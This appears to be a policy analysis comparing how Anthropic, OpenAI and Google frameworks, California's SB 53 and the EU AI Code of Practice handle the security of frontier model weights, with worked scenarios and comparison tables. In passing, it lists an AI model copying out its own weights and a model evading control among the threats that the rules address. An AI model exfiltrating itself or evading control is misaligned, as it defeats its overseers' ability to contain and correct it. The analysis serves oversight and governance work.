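"Highly capable" means past the automated research threshold, which Anthropic reportedly considered met in November 2026. In the first situation, where Anthropic leads, the argument for safety has to follow Anthropic's industry recommendations, which at that threshold probably mean security at about SL4. A level that Anthropic otherwise only recommends could therefore become close to mandatory.

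One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay. If that rival is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has the lead that one duty requires, and its competitors are not all strong on safety, as the other requires. This exemption follows from the collective-action argument, but with several developers near the frontier, it may usually apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

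Anthropic's policy also covers marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already cause. If Anthropic relies partly on low marginal risk to justify proceeding when industry-wide risk is high, it has to compare its protections with its competitors' in its Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

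### A rival's weak security and a rival's progress

People who argue against acting alone often combine two claims. One is that a rival's unprotected model makes it less valuable to secure your own, and the other is that stopping alone does harm.

An example with invented figures shows when the claim about security holds. Suppose developer A's model weights have a 10% chance each year of being stolen and spread, which would cause $20 billion of harm, and A can reduce that chance to 1%. Developer B also has a dangerous model, and the theft of one model does not affect the chance that the other is stolen. If both models spread, attackers would use the more dangerous one, so the total harm would be the harm from that model alone.

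| Annual chance that B's weights spread | Annual value of A's improvement if B's model is equally dangerous | Annual value if B's model is less capable and would cause $5 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 10% | $1.62 billion | About $1.76 billion |
| 100% (already public) | Nothing | $1.35 billion |

Each value is 9% of the difference between $20 billion and the expected harm from B's model. For example, if the models are equally dangerous and B's weights have a 10% chance of spreading, the value is 9% × ($20 billion − $2 billion).

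A's security improvement becomes worthless only if B's model is just as dangerous and its weights are certain to spread. If B's security is merely weak, A's improvement loses at most a tenth of its value. If B's model is less capable, securing A's model is still worth $1.35 billion a year, even after B's weights are on the internet. Google also assumes models of similar capability when it argues for flexibility.

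The example is unfair to Google in one way, because real thieves can choose their target. If A improves its security, a thief may try B instead, and if that theft succeeds, A has prevented nothing. This is a good reason to want the whole field to adopt a security level. But the argument also depends on B's model being good enough for the thief's purpose, so the developer with the most capable model has the weakest excuse for not acting alone.

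Whether stopping alone does harm depends on how far ahead A is and how long it has to stop. If new security takes three months to install and B is a year behind, A can stop and still lead. If B is only one month behind, it will probably overtake A. A developer with a narrow lead and a uniquely dangerous model therefore has a lot to gain from better security but also a lot to lose from a long pause.

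The danger of stopping also does not justify delaying measures that A can introduce while it continues working, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a substantial burden, but a far smaller one than halting development.

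Fear of careless rivals is itself a reason for strong security, since A's lead is worth little if B can steal the weights.

### Deadlock and secrecy

Conditional promises may never lead to better security. Suppose three developers each protect their weights at SL2 and agree that everyone should reach SL4. Each can point to the other two as a reason to wait, so all three can stay at SL2 without breaking a promise.

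OpenAI's third condition offers some protection against a race to the bottom because it requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites. If every company had the same clause, the one with the weakest safeguards could not use it. Google's adequacy clause only requires a company to match others. Neither clause gives companies a reason to move from SL2 to SL4.

GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. Six weeks after the rewrite, Meta softened its own rule for the most dangerous models. The timing fits GovAI's concern, but there is no evidence that Meta was responding to Anthropic.

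Anthropic's third duty partly addresses the deadlock, because it applies as soon as a single competitor finds a better measure. GovAI welcomes it for this reason. However, the duty covers only measures that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, and it does not require Anthropic to delay anything. It could lead Anthropic to adopt a cheap improvement in access controls, but probably not a completely isolated data centre.

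Another problem is that developers have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so rivals cannot easily judge them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations it describes applies. For example, rivals cannot judge OpenAI's level of security from its framework, as Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

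Uncertainty about rivals' safeguards has opposite effects under the two policies. If OpenAI cannot confirm that a rival lacks safeguards, section 4.3 does not allow it to relax its own, whereas Anthropic's duty to match its competitors does not apply if it cannot establish that they are safe. Someone who cared most about security would therefore prefer OpenAI's arrangement.

An outside assessor with access to several companies could confirm that each had reached a given security level without revealing how, which would make conditional promises much easier to apply. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an independent assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

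### Whether a firm promise influences rivals

A company that binds itself may persuade rivals to do the same, but the collective-action argument mostly treats their behaviour as fixed. GovAI notes that 11 companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. It also argues that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. It does not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway.

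Dario Amodei says one way Anthropic influences its rivals is through hiring. When new recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff.

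Zvi quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second or joint first place. If so, step 3 of the collective-action argument is too pessimistic, because a company that lost its lead by pausing would keep some of its influence.

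But a promise to stop influences rivals only if they believe it, and GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. It also reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

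OpenAI has to judge whether weaker safeguards would meaningfully increase overall risk, and it still benefits if the answer is no. Anthropic has the same incentive when it analyses marginal risk. Approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a useful check, but an internal one.

GovAI also says that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. OpenAI too says global standards would help with collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

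### Slowing down in late 2026

It is not clear whether any company has publicly invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using section 4.3. Google could rely on a rival's weaker security without telling anyone, so Google's silence would not show that it had never done this.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly slowed down. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it was pausing internal training or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

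Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

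This is some evidence that a leading developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks and use the time to improve security. It is much weaker evidence that one could pause long enough to reach SL5, which could take years. OpenAI was also holding back a model during the same period, so Anthropic was not entirely alone.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so here too the company does less on its own than it thinks developers should.

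## How laws and codes turn framework wording into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state penalise large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Developers still write these frameworks themselves, so their choice between "will" and "recommend" now has legal consequences. The European Union instead published a code of practice with common security measures. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

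### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

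Under SB 53, a company only has to describe its security practices and then follow them. The law doesn't set a minimum security level, specify which attackers to defend against or list any controls. The framework must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the company chooses which ones. A company that accurately described mediocre security would probably satisfy the duty to publish.

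Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a missing control that affects three models for six months could count as one violation or many.

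### How the wording changes the duty

Suppose a company's model has passed one of its capability thresholds, and an outside test shows that the weights have only SL2 protection. Whether the company has broken SB 53 depends largely on what it had already written in its framework.

| Clause in the company's framework | Has the company failed to comply with it? |
|---|---|
| "We recommend SL3 for models at this threshold." | No |
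| "We will apply SL3 or confirm that our existing security is adequate." | Only if it never made that assessment |
| "We will apply security appropriate to the risk." | Possibly, but this would be hard to prove |
| "We will apply SL3 before we train the model further." | Yes, if it has continued training |

Google's acceptance rule resembles the second clause. If Google relied on that rule to comply with SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that Google had not honestly assessed its security as adequate. Showing that Google had missed its recommended security level would not be enough.

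The law therefore gives companies a reason to write weaker frameworks. A developer that names a security level takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids, even if the rival has worse security. The small penalty limits this effect, and a company may still want to make a firm promise to reassure customers or recruits. But a lawyer reviewing a draft would have good reason to replace "will" with "recommend".

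SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, so recommending a measure rather than requiring it protects a developer somewhat less. No frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not make them about whether it follows its framework. A company that knowingly made a false claim that its weights met SL3 could not defend itself by pointing out that its framework only recommended that level. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest overestimate of a company's security might be lawful.

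A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's insider footnote of May 2025, which narrowed the security standard days before a model had to meet it, would probably have been lawful under this rule. In its announcement about complying with SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". That is accurate, though the law still allows a company to abandon a commitment if it discloses the change.

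### Evidence and incident reports

The attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach of a security clause from public documents alone. Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect their cybersecurity, and descriptions of how they secure model weights are an obvious candidate. They must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it.

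Employees may be a better source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. If a framework promised that two people would have to approve access to the weights, an engineer in a covered job could report that the company had stopped requiring this.

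A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in January and sells them in March, and the buyer uses them to hurt people in October. The theft would not trigger the 15-day duty in January. By the time it did, the best chance to warn other developers or prepare defences would have passed. The company might not discover that the harm was connected to the theft.

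Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal legislation would remove this condition. Its definition of a critical incident includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This fits the risk much better, because the harm may take months to appear.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some of the reasons for protecting model weights. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A foreign state that used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research would not obviously fit this definition. Google and Anthropic, however, recommend some of their highest security levels because of automated research.

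### Which document a regulator would enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document separate from their better-known safety policies. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail how it plans to comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers how Anthropic protects model weights and sorts model capabilities into tiers. Anthropic described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

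The current Anthropic policy keeps this division, using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaving statutory definitions to the compliance documents. OpenAI makes the division just as explicit. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists measures for protecting weights, "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond current law.

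SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI and Anthropic have each identified which document that is. A regulator would probably start with that document, which would leave some of the best-known security clauses outside the duty to comply. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections appears in the Responsible Scaling Policy, though its compliance framework may contain something similar.

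The voluntary policies arguably belong to a company's legal framework too. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the older, voluntary policies well. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and its compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. Anthropic concedes that its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". A court could therefore treat a voluntary policy as part of the company's legal framework, or at least the passages that the company incorporates by reference.

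This reading would make every voluntary policy binding, giving companies even more reason to delete ambitious promises from them. With a separate compliance document, a company can keep ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short. But readers then have to know which document is enforceable, and the firmer clause may be in the one that isn't.

The ban on misleading statements applies wherever the statement appears. If OpenAI claimed in the Preparedness Framework to have a security control that it knew it lacked, the attorney general could challenge the claim without showing that the document is OpenAI's legal framework. A broken promise is harder to challenge as misleading, because the company may have meant to keep it and later changed its mind.

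SB 53 does little to restrict voluntary policies. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the rule on stopping development. Because the rule was in that voluntary policy, removing it probably did not count as modifying the framework that SB 53 requires.

The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is about containing models, so it may not determine how courts will interpret a clause on protecting weights from theft.

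### The security goal in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding for companies because they don't write all of its terms. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories commit to an adequate level of cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure, from development until they publish or securely delete the weights.

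Each signatory must define a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors". The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities. xAI, which has signed this chapter, uses the Code's term in its promise to keep a documented Security Goal.

The list does not name states. However, a company whose model could automate AI research would struggle to argue that it did not expect a state to want the weights. The reference to expected capabilities also makes it harder for companies to put off planning for stronger attackers until a model is finished.

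The duty to include insiders could matter for Anthropic, which has signed the Code. If its Security Goal repeated the revised ASL-3 standard, it would cover some insiders but exclude sophisticated ones. Anthropic could argue that this was enough, because the Code does not specify how capable an insider the company must plan for. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, could reply that the goal was inadequate for a model with dangerous capabilities.

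The Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A rival's weak security is not grounds for exemption, so the exception is much narrower than Google's adequacy clause, which allows comparisons with models that are poorly secured but not public.

### The listed measures and their alternatives

An appendix to the Code lists security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. The table gives the main ones.

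| Area | What the measures should achieve | Examples from the list |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malware out of the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules for portable storage, regular software updates |
| Stored and running weights | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised access | A register of all locations, encryption with at least 256-bit security, confidential computing "as appropriate", restricted entry to data centres |
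| Interfaces to the weights | Limit who and what can reach the weights, and how much data can leave | Access reviews at least every six months, security reviews of the software, limits on output rates |
| Insiders, including AI models | Reduce theft and sabotage by staff or by a model | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks for tampering in training data |
| Assurance | Find weaknesses and respond to attacks | Simulated attacks, outside reviews, integrity tests for staff, monitoring of devices and networks |

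A company may replace a listed measure, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. For example, one of the Code's objectives is to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, and a suggested measure is access controls that raise an alert when someone tries. A company whose machines physically cannot connect to other devices might achieve the objective without those alerts. Companies can therefore adopt better tools while auditors still have a list to start from, which combines the advantages of the two kinds of requirement that ISO and IEC distinguish.

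The Code's list combines measures from several RAND security levels. A register of copies of the weights is an SL2 measure, interfaces that make copying them difficult are SL3, and confidential computing and integrity tests for staff are SL4. The Code also covers a model that copies out its own weights. Several of the more demanding measures apply only "as appropriate", and companies may phase measures in as a model's capabilities grow, so a signatory could comply with the list without reaching SL4, or even SL3.

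The Code sets a firmer consequence for inadequate protection than most company frameworks do. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks, including those from theft, are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must improve its protections and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. OpenAI's compliance document explicitly rules out deployment when the remaining risk is too high, whereas the Code also makes further development conditional on acceptable risk.

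Under the Code, a signatory still judges whether the risk is acceptable, but it must define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, justify how it uses them, and include a safety margin that allows for protections failing. It must also explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, whereas Google's adequacy clause requires no such explanation.

That report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. The company must justify any alternatives it used to the listed measures. The AI Office usually receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security laws require. It can therefore check details too sensitive to publish, such as how many people can access the weights.

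### What happened to RAND SL3

An earlier draft of the Code, the third, seems to have set a numerical minimum. The Commission released that draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws mainly on the third draft, an imaginary developer promises security that meets "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stronger protection for riskier models.

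The sample requires SL3 before the company develops a model that could help with major cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It requires SL4 or higher for a model that could substantially automate AI research, although METR notes that nobody had yet developed security at that level. METR also drew on existing company policies and allowed developers to adapt its examples, so the sample is good but indirect evidence of what the draft required.

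The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of "other relevant guidance". When a company explains in its Model Report how its protections meet its Security Goal, it must state how far they align with relevant standards or other such guidance, but it does not have to reach any RAND level.

The Code still defines security by the attacker, and its two kinds of attacker are the ones in RAND's class OC3, but it no longer includes RAND's fixed description of their staff, budget and access. A signatory could therefore name both an outside attacker and an insider while planning only for a small criminal gang and an ordinary employee. The AI Office would then have to argue that this goal was inadequate, whereas an SL3 minimum would have ruled it out.

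There were reasonable grounds for dropping the number, since a bare reference to SL3 is ambiguous and a goal that a company sets for each model can rise as models improve. But the Code could have addressed both points by requiring companies to protect against at least the attackers covered by SL3, without prescribing the measures.

### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page the Commission keeps updated, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, claiming the Code restricts innovation.

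Meta has not signed the voluntary Code, so it must show by other means that its security is adequate under the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests that companies that have not signed compare their measures with the Code's list and explain any gaps. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code's list could therefore still influence Meta's security.

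For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It initially promised some leniency on commitments that might take time to implement, such as the cybersecurity measures. If a company had not finished implementing them when it signed, the AI Office would presume good faith and work with it. That leniency was sensible in 2025, weeks after the Code appeared, but it is harder to justify for a company that has had more than a year.

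The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's duties for these models began. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for information could reveal whether a company had limited how many people can copy its weights. Access to the model alone would reveal much less, since a model's answers provide little evidence of how well the company guards the weights.

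A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would still have to comply with the AI Act. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version. The Commission could again propose a fixed security level, but companies could decline to sign that version and try to show compliance another way.

### Audits and newer measures

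According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. The enacted law dropped this requirement and instead requires companies to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and protections, which is much weaker than a duty to hire an auditor.

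New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits would help most where a framework makes a definite commitment. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own framework, as under the Californian proposal, would have to pass a company that recommended SL3 but stayed at SL2. To judge whether SL2 was good enough, the auditor would need an external standard.

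The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it would face no legal penalty under the accord for protecting its weights poorly.

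## What the frameworks guarantee, and how outsiders can check

The laws mostly hold companies to the wording of their own frameworks, so a good way to test a framework is to work out what it would require in a specific situation. The two cases below apply the current Google, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks to a company whose security lags behind its model's capabilities, and to one whose security turns out to be weaker than it had claimed.

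### A model that automates research, with SL4 a year away

Suppose a company has trained a model that can automate AI research. The company secures the model's weights at about SL3 on RAND's scale and needs another year to reach SL4. Google and Anthropic both recommend about SL4 for such a model, while OpenAI does not use RAND's scale.

The companies define this ability differently. Google sets its threshold at a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement higher. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or, for several months, let the company make a generation of progress (such as from its o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model that only matched human researchers might count as High at OpenAI, which would call for the ordinary security controls but not a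 halt. The table assumes that the model has crossed all three companies' thresholds.

| Question | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May training continue? | Yes, if Google judges its security adequate; the rule does not say what happens if it doesn't (§1.3.5) | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical (§2.2), and then only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk (§4.2, §4.4) | Yes, unless Anthropic's lead or its rivals' strong safety measures trigger a duty to delay (Appendix A) |
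| May staff use the model? | Yes, on the same security condition; high-risk uses also need an approved risk assessment and safety case (§1.3.5, §3.1.2) | On the same conditions as training (§4.4) | On the same conditions as training (Appendix A) |
| May the company release it? | On the same conditions as high-risk internal use (§1.3.5, §3.1.2) | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of that release (§4.2) | On the same conditions as training (Appendix A) |
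| Who decides? | "The appropriate governance function" for release and high-risk internal use (§3.1.2); nobody named for the security judgment (§1.3.5) | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision (Appendix B) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role (§3.4) |
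| What must it disclose? | No duty to tell the public; Google "aims" to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk (§5.2) | For major deployments, the test results, reasons and safeguards, with redactions (§5.2) | An analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones (§3.1); in Risk Reports, whether Anthropic meets its own recommendation (§3.3) |

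None of the companies would have to wait for SL4 simply because its model had crossed the threshold.

Under Google's adequacy clause, an internal judgment that security is adequate could let the work continue and also remove the reason to report it, because Google would probably not describe the model's risk as "unmitigated" after making that judgment.

Google might also make that judgment late. The framework schedules a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but a model that automates research could be most valuable inside the company and be used there for months. Google can use alert thresholds and data on its own research progress to notice such a model sooner, but it sets no deadline for fully assessing a model that stays internal.

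Only OpenAI's rule begins with a halt, but the length of the halt depends on a standard that version 2 of its framework does not define. The halt would have to last a year if OpenAI decided that nothing below SL4 would sufficiently minimise the risk, but it could end within days if OpenAI decided that its existing controls were enough and wrote them down as the standard.

Astra is the closest precedent. OpenAI restarted its largest training run three weeks after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, although on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This shows that OpenAI will stop some work for weeks. But the controls it described were mainly software and network restrictions, whereas SL4 also needs new hardware, so the episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would wait a year.

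OpenAI anticipated this problem in its 2025 explanation of the High threshold for self-improvement, where it wrote that it would need to have made "significant progress" on security by that point to be ready for Critical. A company still a year away from the security it needed would have missed that aim, but the framework sets no consequence for missing it.

OpenAI's current decision process is also slightly unclear. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing the safeguards for each deployment it covers. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording, or some decisions may no longer go to the group.

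The security level that Anthropic's framework guarantees depends on how far behind its rivals are. If Anthropic had a clear lead, its duty to delay would probably require about SL4, but only while Anthropic believed the lead was significant. If its nearest rival were nine months behind, the duty would end before SL4 was ready, and Anthropic could then go ahead with SL3.

Outsiders would probably learn most from Anthropic, because its reporting duty can apply to a model it never releases. OpenAI's duty covers "major deployments", a term it does not define. A large internal deployment might count, since OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its own staff use, but OpenAI could also read the term to mean only public releases.

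### When security was weaker than described

Suppose a company releases a model and states that no employee acting alone can copy the weights. Four months later, an internal test shows that each engineer in a small group could have done so all along. The company has found no sign that any of them did.

Google would have to review its framework early if it had reasonable grounds to think that its adherence had been "materially undermined" (§5.1). However, it does not commit to any particular control, so it could argue that it had adhered throughout. Google says it continually improves its security infrastructure in response to tests (§1.3.4), which suggests that it would fix the gap. It does not promise to correct the public description, and it would inform governments only under the limited aim in §5.2.

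OpenAI would have to "validate the information" and review whether its safeguards were sufficient (§4.2). If the gap violated a required security practice, OpenAI would also have to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" (§5.1). The public might eventually learn about the gap, because OpenAI promises periodic public summaries of security findings and its efforts to fix them (Appendix C.3). It does not say how often it will publish these summaries.

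Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks "may no longer hold" (§2.5). If OpenAI had listed single-person access to the weights among them, the test result would show that the justification had failed. OpenAI does not say that it will publish these records.

Anthropic has the clearest duty to report the problem. It must discuss noteworthy cases in which its practices differed from its previous Risk Report, and what they meant for the level of risk (§3.3). If an employee reported the gap as a breach of the policy, and Anthropic confirmed both the breach and a material safety risk, it would have to notify its board promptly. It "may" also notify the public (§4).

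Anthropic could take about seven months to disclose the gap publicly after finding it. Its Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each need only cover events up to a date that can be 30 days before publication. If Anthropic found the gap the day after that date, it could leave the gap out of that report and disclose it in the next one.

None of the three texts explicitly requires the company to withdraw the model or pause development. Withdrawal would not help much with theft, since a thief would already have a copy. The company would do more good by closing the security gap, searching the access logs for signs of copying, and warning governments and other developers if it found any. OpenAI's required practices include logging access, so OpenAI should at least have records to search.

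Companies sometimes go further than their frameworks require, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also said that later tests led it to believe the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Its post doesn't describe those tests, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

A description can also become wrong without anyone having lied. According to CNA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber helped it develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. A company could describe its isolation accurately in October and learn in November that attackers had a way through it. Companies therefore have a reason to report changes between scheduled reports, and outsiders have a reason not to treat every correction as evidence of bad faith.

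### Outcomes, measures and processes

These cases show how much depends on exactly what a company guarantees. It can guarantee an outcome, such as that no attacker in a given class will steal the weights; a measure, such as that two people approve every access; or a process, in which someone assesses the security and reports the result.

| Company | Outcome | Measure | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
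| Google | None; it only recommends levels that imply resistance to certain attackers | No specific control; it gives examples | It assesses models, reviews deployment safeguards and checks its adherence at least once a year |
| OpenAI | It will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, in its own judgment | It requires the practices in Appendix C.3 at High | Its staff report on capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders audit its security |
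| Anthropic | None against future attackers | It will keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3, with the option of reporting deviations | It publishes Risk Reports and commissions outside reviews |

Google mainly guarantees a process, OpenAI guarantees both security measures and a process, and Anthropic guarantees a minimum set of measures and a detailed process. None of them guarantees that its model weights will withstand a named class of attacker.

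It would be hard to hold a company to such a guarantee anyway, because several years without a known theft is weak evidence of good security. Suppose company A has a 5% chance of losing its weights each year and company B has a 20% chance. Company A has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of going three years without a theft, but company B still has about a 51% chance (0.8³). The evidence is even weaker if some thefts go unnoticed.

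An auditor can check a measure directly, but outsiders learn much from the check only if the measure is well chosen. The practices in OpenAI's Appendix C.3 are too general to separate SL3 from SL4, so checking them would not settle which level is met in the automated research case. Settling that depends heavily on the missing Critical standard.

A process is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can see whether a report appeared on time. But a company can follow the process and still have poor security, as long as it reports that. The value of the process depends on whether a reader of the report can make the company act on it.

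### Certificates and audits

Much of the public evidence about security consists of references to general standards. OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701. The first two cover information security management and cloud services, and the other two mostly concern personal data. "Aligned" is a weaker claim than "certified", because a company can judge its own alignment. Like xAI, OpenAI supports its programme with SOC 2 Type II evaluations.

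Complying with these standards can show that a company removes former employees' accounts and keeps its software up to date, which matters because thieves often use simple methods. But the standards were not written for frontier models, and complying with them does not establish that a company meets a RAND security level.

OpenAI's Appendix C.3 promises a better check, in which auditors confirm both compliance with standards and "robustness against identified threats". Testing robustness properly would mean simulating an attack, which could provide a great deal of evidence about weight security. But OpenAI does not promise to publish its threat models, so if a public summary said only that the controls had passed, readers would not know how strong an attack the auditors had simulated.

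Google says its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments". It does not say who carries them out and does not promise to publish the results. Its safety cases concern deployment safeguards rather than the security of the weights.

Outside testing of a model differs from an audit of its security. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such testers can learn how much damage a thief could do with the model, but not how hard it would be to steal.

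To judge security against theft, an outsider would need to know what access the auditors started with, how long they had, which copies of the weights they targeted and how far they got. A company could publish all of this in a paragraph once it had fixed the weaknesses the auditors found.

### Anthropic's two outside reviews

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In an external review, one or more organisations read the Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning and of Anthropic's redactions. In a procedural review, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments.

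External review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

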